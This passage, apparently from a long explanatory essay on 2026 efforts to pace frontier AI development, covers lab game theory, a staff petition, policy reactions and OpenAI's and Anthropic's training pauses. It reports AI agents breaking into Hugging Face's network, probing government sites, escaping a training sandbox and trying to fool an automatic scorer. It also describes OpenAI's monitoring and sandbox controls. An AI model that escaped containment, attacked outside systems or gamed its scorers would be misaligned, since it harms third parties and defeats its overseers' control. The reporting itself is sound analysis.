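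In reality labs choose again and again, which gives them a reason to behave. Suppose A and B choose every few months, and each promises to race for good if the other ever cheats. A cheat gains one point at once (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If d is the chance that another round will follow, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d/(1 − d),

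which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. If the cheat can hide for one extra round, d has to be at least about 0.71, so slow detection makes an agreement more fragile. So does the belief that one lead could settle the race for good, for example because the winner's AI would go on to build its own successors. A lab that believes this doesn't expect many more rounds.

The payoff of 4 for racing alone applies only if the winner can benefit from its lead, and an uncontrolled model could harm its maker as much as anyone else. Suppose this danger lowers that payoff to 2.5 and doesn't change the others. A now does better to pace if B paces (3 against 2.5), but still does better to race if B races (2 against 1). Joint pacing is therefore stable, because neither lab gains by switching to racing. Joint racing is also stable, so the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other.

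Let p be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will pace. A can expect 3p + (1 − p) from pacing and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Pacing comes out ahead only if p is more than two-thirds, which is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor. (A disaster might also hurt the lab that held back. If that cut its payoff from 1 to 0.5, it would need to be more than 75% confident.)

A lab would gain by pacing whatever its rival did only if racing together were worse than being left behind, say 0.5 each instead of 2. Someone who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone may well believe that. But if one racing lab is enough to cause the catastrophe, holding back alone doesn't prevent it, so even the most frightened researchers have reason to want an agreement. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI similarly thought that nobody would stop alone and that survival therefore depended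 on coordination.

The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to prefer the lower figure of 2.5. OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own network as well as other people's, and OpenAI paused some training as a result. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models during security tests, so the danger isn't limited to one careless lab. But both companies remained among the leading labs. A lab could reasonably conclude that accidents have so far harmed labs much less than losing a lead would.

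The table also covers only the two labs. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests and still had to rebuild its machines. The economics blog Noahpinion also warns about biological weapons, and suggests that slower AI might allow time to improve security around biology labs. If a race puts enough outsiders at risk, pacing could be better for society even where both labs would rather race. In that case trust between the labs won't help, and somebody else has to make them slow down.

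### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

In a statement published on July 28, AI company staff wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. They said leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They added that society might need time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country, they wrote, was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to pace frontier AI development as a whole.

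In their letter, 1,134 AI staff asked only that the US government support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the letter was "not a call to stop". The letter does not specify a limit on the speed of AI development, an event that would trigger one, or a penalty for ignoring it.

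The signatories mainly feared AI that does AI research, whereas Altman talked about society strengthening its defenses against capabilities that models already had. But the signatories also list security measures among the uses for the extra time, so a tool for pacing would serve both purposes.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the petition's signatures from the first day, lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the petition a few days later.

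Those numbers look smaller relative to the size of the companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a calculation based on LinkedIn's staff figures, suggesting that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But the list was only hours old, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Staff from xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, were conspicuously missing.

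Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and the company officially endorsed it, as did Anthropic. Altman was not among the prominent signatories. OpenAI's endorsement also placed the need for pacing further in the future than his remarks that week did. The company expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", while Altman was telling reporters about a need to do so as models became more capable.

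Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He wanted them to ask for the option to stop, called "pace" a weasel word, and doubted that security measures would restrain an AI that could improve itself. thezvi agreed with a good deal of this but thought that many people would not have signed if the petition had said "stop". That is probably right, so the signatures show only that many insiders want society to be able to slow AI down, not how many would use that ability now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause".

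### Why they wanted the government to check

In the two-lab example, lab A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that lab B is pacing, and a promise from B's chief executive is unlikely to be enough. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification would raise A's confidence in B, and common rules would lower the reward for cheating.

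Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, proposed starting with openness inside the United States. Companies would disclose more about what they were training, how they used new models internally and what safeguards they had. Verifiable international agreements would come later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would begin designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

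Inspectors would need something definite to check. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. This directly addresses the danger of AI speeding up its own development, and a completion date is easier to define than a level of intelligence. The paper also considers a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. It says this would probably be the best system in the end, but would take longer to prepare and could be hard to run well. Auditors would have to recognise when a company's models were automating AI research, which could be very unclear at a company where AI writes most of the code.

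Some of the technical work has begun. thezvi pointed to MIRI research that found a model's internal calculations are exactly reproducible if its operator reports enough information. An inspector could therefore rerun a sample of a lab's declared work to check whether the results match. That would catch a lab that lied about what a known data centre was doing, but it wouldn't reveal a data centre the lab had never declared.

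Choosing who would oversee pacing is also difficult. By Nolan's account, the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. It also represented one of the competing countries, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust American inspectors. An international body could be hard to establish too, as one reader of thezvi's post doubted that Washington would let one make decisions about an important military technology. One suggestion in the post was to begin with just the United States and China, which would at least reduce the number of governments that had to agree.

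### People who might lose

Developers of open-weight models have good reason to be suspicious of pacing. A company with a closed model can release it to a few customers, watch how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. An open-weight release is permanent, so a cautious regulator would probably hold it back longer. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied support for a letter arguing that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed it. Four days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling the future.

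Zuckerberg also disagreed with the pacing petition, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026), although Meta's own chief scientist had signed it. He and Huang have commercial reasons for their views, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race. But Altman shares their fear of a small group controlling the best AI, and it doesn't become foolish because it suits Nvidia. OpenAI backed the open-weights letter and the pacing petition within a week. The two are compatible only if the limits apply to the most dangerous models and leave the rest alone. (Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies' enthusiasm for openness was genuine.)

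The paperwork could hurt smaller firms. If complying with a pacing law cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. Exempting developers below the frontier would avoid most of this harm. It might also help small developers, because they could keep improving while the leaders held back.

Confusing rules can also hurt companies that buy AI rather than build it. Fortune (2026) reported on August 4 that Senate Democrats blamed the administration's lack of clarity for driving American businesses towards cheaper Chinese AI. They were criticizing existing rules, but a badly written pacing law could have the same effect.

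Pacing could do the most harm to people waiting for cures that AI might discover. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and slower AI development delays a cure by six months, about 50,000 people would die who might otherwise have lived.

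A six-month delay in training a model would usually delay a cure by less than that. Running clinical trials and building factories take time whichever model found the drug, and researchers could keep using the models they had. Some patients might still die because of the delay, and it would be dishonest to tell them that pacing was in their interest. Amodei argued for slowing down anyway, because he thought efforts to prevent the risks had to keep up, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

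So some people do lose from pacing. A policy can still be worth having in that case, but someone has to make that decision on their behalf. Altman seems to have recognised this. Axios reported that he wanted government to control the tools for pacing and make the decisions about using them, so that they would go through a democratic process.

### Trump, China and Kimi K3

Trump gave his view on the same day as Altman. *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) has the fullest version. The president mentioned possible controls and the risk of coming second to China, but also said that the United States led China "by a lot" and that China had "virtually no controls". He described the situation as "freewheeling a little bit", so he had to be "careful in both ways". He also said he did not want to keep people he knew from "doing great work here". Huang was in the Oval Office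 as he spoke.

Trump's reason was that whoever wins with AI "is going to win". In terms of the two-lab example, he thinks the reward for racing alone is far more than 4 and being left behind is a disaster. Anyone with those payoffs would race even if they were certain the other side was holding back. His willingness to consider controls suggests he took the accident seriously, but he was thinking about controls that would let the country keep its lead.

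How much American labs could slow down on their own depends on their lead over Chinese developers. In May, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. If the lead is eight months and Chinese developers keep up their present speed, American labs could stop completely for six months and still be two months ahead. If they halved their speed instead, they would lose half a month of their lead every month, and it would last 16 months.

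Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, rivalled the best American models, which made these calculations look optimistic. If the real lead was only two months, American labs working at half speed would lose it in four. Amodei's estimate in November was longer. He wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both descriptions could be right, because a Chinese model can match the best AI on sale in the United States and still trail what American labs are testing in private.

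The lead might also shrink more slowly than this arithmetic suggests. Chinese developers have been accused of distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one, and Amodei called in July for tighter controls on distillation and chips. If Chinese labs depend on copying American models, they would have less to copy if American labs slowed down. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

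Kimi K3 also weakens the case for a long American slowdown because anyone can download it. No government can take it away from criminals, and defenders have to prepare for it whatever American labs do next. This makes hardening computer systems more urgent and a slowdown by American labs less effective. A slowdown of a few weeks or months would probably be acceptable, but one that Chinese developers didn't join would become very hard to justify after a year or two.

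A deal with China would remove much of the difficulty of pacing AI. In May, the Axios newsletter reported plans for an American-Chinese protocol on AI safety, along with the argument that it was possible only because the United States was ahead. By that argument, the United States should negotiate before it loses its lead. But many politicians took the more familiar approach of trying to beat Chinese competitors. In a letter of July 29, Senator Tom Cotton proposed extending the government's ban on DeepSeek to other Chinese models, forbidding federal contractors to use them, and building up American open models to compete with them.

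### Antitrust and regulatory capture

Even labs that trusted one another might not be legally free to agree on a pace. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between OpenAI and Google to delay their better products could look like one. Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the petition but warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Any lab may legally delay its own model, but it would then be pacing alone.

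Altman responded in September in a post quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). He welcomed consistent federal safety rules and independent auditors, but said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start work. This is reasonable for safety measures that each company can adopt by itself, but not for an agreement on speed, which carries the legal risk. The government could remove that risk by setting the limit itself or by getting Congress to exempt such agreements, which gave the labs another practical reason to go to Washington.

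The AI companies aroused suspicion by going to Washington. Vice President JD Vance said in September that so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". After Amodei called for slower development, Karpf (2026) gave a more detailed objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that Anthropic was winning the race, had recorded two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself.

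O'Callahan (2026), a Google software engineer who had signed the petition, replied to this kind of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, before Karpf wrote. He believed that every signatory he knew was sincere, and suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because taking the warning at face value would be frightening. He can judge his colleagues' honesty well, but a rule can favour the company that proposes it even if everyone there means well.

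Pacing may not be in every lab's interest once one lab is ahead, as the two-lab example shows. Suppose joint pacing would keep A in front, making it worth 3.7 to A and only 1.8 to B. B would be right to refuse, because it would get 2 from a race it still has some chance of winning. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, which is some evidence that their companies didn't expect it to put them at a disadvantage. They may have had less to fear than a newcomer, since a limit that protected the leader would also protect them from labs further behind.

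A fair pacing law would bind the leading developers first and exempt those well behind the frontier. It would also let outsiders check the results, and it would expire unless renewed. These terms wouldn't rule out regulatory capture, but a company that wanted pacing only for its own advantage would have less reason to ask for it.

### The accord and Anthropic's six weeks

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all spoken in favour of slowing down, but Trump was against it. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump repeated his argument about winning and called supporters of a slowdown a negative force. Trump then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

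Two weeks later, on September 29, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported the first firm deadlines on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027.

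None of those commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors who know what a lab is training could also check whether it has slowed down. It also helps that Nvidia and Meta joined, given what their chief executives had said in July. The main weaknesses are that the commitments are voluntary and that none of the six companies is Chinese.

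Anthropic went further by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

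Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the pause in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and found that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of its length.

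The two judgments are compatible. Six weeks is a lot for a company to give up when its rivals are close behind, but those rivals keep working, and so do Anthropic's own researchers on smaller experiments. Two or three days is very little time for hardening. At the patching rate in the earlier invented example, where the number of exposed systems halves every 30 days, three days would protect about 7% of them. But Anthropic was trying to make its own model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work on that could help a good deal even if the rest of the world gained only two or three days.

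## Whether OpenAI acted on the argument

When Altman said in late July that developers might have to pace AI, OpenAI had already stopped some of its own training. According to Axios, he said the break-in had forced it to. Over the next few months the company held back a new model, put its largest training run on hold and, in September, stopped training again. OpenAI did slow down, but Altman had asked for time so that society could prepare, and the company spent most of that time fixing its own research systems.

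### What stopped in July and August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives the fullest account of the first steps. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. These models presumably included the research prototype behind most of the attack. Restricting it slowed research but did not delay a product. Staff restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

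The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this second stage of training, after a model has learned to predict text, it attempts tasks, often with tools, and the training process rewards the attempts that score well. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while the company continued smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

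*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on products for customers continued during the pause. It describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

The exact dates of the two weeks are unclear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the company's first halt in July, while Nolan (2026) places it in August. The halt may have run from one month into the next.

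On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra, the model it planned to release next, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had delayed the release. The company had also halted some "internal activities" with the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article from Rep. Lieu's office on the California congressman's website.

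Forlini wrote that Astra met the Critical threshold, and that the framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development when that happened. OpenAI wrote in its post only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. If Forlini is right, the company was doing what it had already promised to do. It would deserve more credit if the post is right, because it would have stopped somewhat earlier than it had to.

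Holding back Astra was the step closest to Altman's July argument, because criminals can't use a model that its developer hasn't released. OpenAI announced Astra in the first days of September, a little under four weeks after Axios reported the delay. The actual delay depends on when OpenAI originally meant to release the model. If it was 27 days, and owners patched at the invented rate used earlier, which halves the number of exposed systems every 30 days, they would have protected about 46% of the systems exposed at the start. That is a useful amount, although it covers only flaws that already had a patch.

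### The new controls

Some of the August measures were permanent. OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any job that ran code written by a model, and it removed shared services that agents might break into. It designed the new network controls so that a single compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. In July, the agents had reached the internet through a single compromised service.

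On August 18, a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused, waiting for staff to move them to the more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. It didn't say how many jobs were waiting or when it expected to finish.

The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine a model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems, which review the agent's tool use, its written reasoning and its full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the run.

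That is a big improvement on July, when OpenAI learned of the attack about six days after Hugging Face had ended it. But software can still do a lot in an hour. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit's control, describes the attack as lasting a weekend. Over two days, the 17,000 recorded actions come to about 350 an hour.

The coalition also questions how quickly OpenAI resumed testing the same models in early July after only partial repairs. The same question applies to August. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the new controls were adequate.

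OpenAI estimated that monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference (running a trained model) being monitored. The company would not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The overhead may slow OpenAI down more than the two-week pause did, because it is ongoing. Monitored work that used to need 100 units of computing now needs 120. If computing power is all that limits a job and OpenAI doesn't give it any more, the job now takes twelve months to do what used to take ten. That is a loss of two months every year, more than four times the length of the pause. But this applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI can buy more computers to make up for it, so the effect on the company as a whole is probably much smaller.

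OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which the first restrictions came immediately after the break-in. Most likely, the break-in prompted the emergency measures, and Astra then led the company to make many of them permanent.

### A second pause

In early September OpenAI was moving quickly again. Besides announcing Astra, it said on September 6 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An AI system that helps with AI research could speed up the development of its successors, which is the opposite of pacing unless the company directs it to safety work. Altman also promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

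On the last weekend of the month, OpenAI said that it had paused training of its latest models again. Condon reported that it did so hours after disclosing its agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed. In November, however, it gave a different reason for the pause, saying that an agent had escaped from a training sandbox. If the escape came after the August changes, those changes were not enough to prevent it.

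The second pause lasted about four weeks. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported on October 23 that the company had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security again and barred frontier models from the internet during training. It is a little surprising that OpenAI did not impose the internet ban in July, given how the agents had reached Hugging Face.

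Anthropic's conduct over the same summer was more like OpenAI's than it first appeared. In mid-August it said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. At the start of September, it disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. Nolan called it the second leading lab to disclose such a pause.

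So each company had stopped some training without an agreement, a law or any assurance that the other would do the same. This is modest evidence against the most pessimistic version of the prisoner's dilemma. Labs will evidently stop for a few weeks when their own models frighten them, but nothing here suggests that either would stop for several months. A company also can't reassure its rivals during a pause if it reveals the pause only afterwards.

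OpenAI paused twice, for about six weeks in total, and was still one of the leading developers at the end of the year. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own without losing its position, at least if it is already near the front.

### Altman's changing reason

In July Altman wanted society to "harden". In an August post, OpenAI reported that it had "further hardened" its own research environments. By then Altman was giving a different reason for slowing down, writing on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

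Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, which goes further than Altman did. He compared the speed of two kinds of progress and didn't describe anything Astra had done. The August post was even vaguer, referring to "signals" from upcoming models. OpenAI may well have seen Astra misbehave, but neither statement establishes that it did.

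On September 2 Altman told Axios, in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that he suspected OpenAI would "from here on" be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He played down the event he had reasoned from in July, saying he didn't want to rest the case on "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto". He now favored caution because progress was so rapid and models were becoming superhuman in many of their abilities.

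This version of the argument is better in one respect, since it no longer rests on a single break-in. But OpenAI held almost all the new evidence, and Altman asked his listeners to "take our word for it" that much stronger models were coming.

The two reasons also imply different end points for a slowdown. Under the July reasoning, developers would have to go slowly until enough owners had repaired their systems, but under the September reasoning, the slowdown can end as soon as OpenAI can control its own models, even if no hospital has installed a patch.

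One innocent explanation for the change is that the summer's disclosures kept exposing failures inside OpenAI, and a company can do far more about its own sandboxes than about a stranger's servers. OpenAI also kept helping outside defenders, for example through the PHP audits. But it didn't tie its pace to their progress. Its stated condition for resuming training in September concerned only its own safeguards.

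Altman did keep one of his September promises. He had said that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would not wait for Congress, and about two weeks later the company paused on its own. The administration had not encouraged it to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said earlier that month, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't, and Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

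### Limits on how capable AI becomes

In 2023 Altman suggested limiting the yearly growth of frontier capability but didn't say how to measure it. In November 2026 his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that uses a score called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

A language model predicts text one token at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly it was surprised by the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ,

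perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N), where n = N.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and raising that to the power of −1/3 gives a perplexity of 4. This means that the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

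One practical advantage of the score is that a lab can measure it after pretraining, before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent. It is also a continuous number, which makes it easier to set a series of limits. Under Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

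Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These positions are compatible because they proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

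Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The new test is more than Altman offered in July, when he wanted society to have "enough" time but did not say how to judge how much was enough. But like OpenAI's September condition for resuming training, the test concerns only the control of AI models.

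Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

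The last of these objections is the most worrying, because a badly designed limit could produce more of the behaviour that started the argument. If labs can't make their models better at predicting text, they will put the effort into the second stage of training, where models learn to get high scores on tasks. OpenAI warned in its August post that such training can teach a model to win rewards without achieving what its developers wanted, which is known as reward hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automatic scorer.

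Labs could also game the test, partly because perplexity depends on the text used. A lab close to the limit could choose text that its model predicts poorly, which would make the model appear further from the limit. An independent body could prevent this by keeping a secret set of texts and running the tests itself, but someone would have to create that body and give it access to the models.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit by comparing open-weight reasoning models' scores on a broad index of AI benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading labs' closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Gains that would have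 taken a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34 months.

Ivanov is rightly unsure whether the result would hold. Labs facing a real limit would work harder on everything it didn't cover, so progress would probably slow by less than the result suggests. Still, a delay of several months would help outside defenders far more than the two or three days that forecasters expected from Anthropic's pause. In the earlier invented example of capability levels, the speed also had to be halved to stop the backlog from growing.

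### Whether the talk was good for business

Suspicion of the labs' motives began with the July staff letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as writing, "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI later did stop twice, which answered part of that complaint.

In September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, republished from The Conversation, made a more detailed charge, listing several ways a slowdown could help the leading companies. Expensive safety standards and tighter limits on chip exports could block smaller competitors, particularly Chinese ones. Voluntary restraint might delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Overstretched labs could recover and earn back what they had spent. And if AI progress was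 levelling off anyway, the companies could use safety as a convenient excuse for the slowdown.

Some of this is plausible. Altman had spent June asking Congress to reject federal approval of models, and a company that pauses voluntarily can argue that nobody needs to force it. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a pause in training could free some for paying customers. But its new monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, so any relief from the pauses was temporary.

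The suggestion about blocking rivals fits some proposals better than others. A costly licence would favour OpenAI over a start-up, but a limit on capability would let smaller labs catch up. OpenAI could still gain if the rules were very expensive to comply with, or if the limit happened to stop Anthropic or Google from pulling away.

The theory that pacing is an excuse for a plateau looks weak. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their models' losses over time, and Kaplan's charts show the losses falling at each company, which means the models were still getting better at predicting text. A company hiding a plateau would be unlikely to publish measurements that could reveal it. OpenAI had also just announced its automated research intern.

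What OpenAI gave up is some evidence that it was sincere, but much of that evidence is ambiguous. The company said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company planning to add a gigawatt of capacity every week. Any company whose agents had broken into someone else's servers would also have had to spend heavily on security, whatever its chief executive thought about pacing.

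OpenAI also decided against selling shares to the public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that Altman thought it would be an "ill-advised moment" to do so because of the work needed on safety and alignment. The decision looks like a serious sacrifice, since a listing could have raised tens of billions of dollars, but it also made commercial sense. The company was still discovering what its agents had done over the summer and would have had to explain that to investors.

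OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores is better evidence that it acted on the argument. Pachocki admitted that the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and no regulator had required OpenAI to publish them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who said this was more than Anthropic had done. Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. Companies that have seen each other's scores have a little more reason to believe a rival's promise to slow down.

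OpenAI's motives were probably mixed, as they usually are in a large company, but they matter less than the critics suggest because the evidence for Altman's argument can be checked independently. Verizon found that organisations had fully patched only about a quarter of the flaws known to be in use by attackers. Neither that finding nor the pace of repairs to PHP's flaws depends on whether Altman was sincere.

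Altman's argument could be right whether or not OpenAI acted on it. If OpenAI had trained its models at full speed all autumn, Altman would have looked like a hypocrite, but society might still have needed time to prepare.

OpenAI's motives matter more when it is the only source for the facts. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra reached the Critical level, whether the monitoring catches most bad behaviour or whether the company had good grounds to resume training in October. OpenAI had a commercial interest in each answer, so its claims deserve some scepticism. The outside auditors it has agreed to hire by December 31 could check all of this if it lets them see the training runs.
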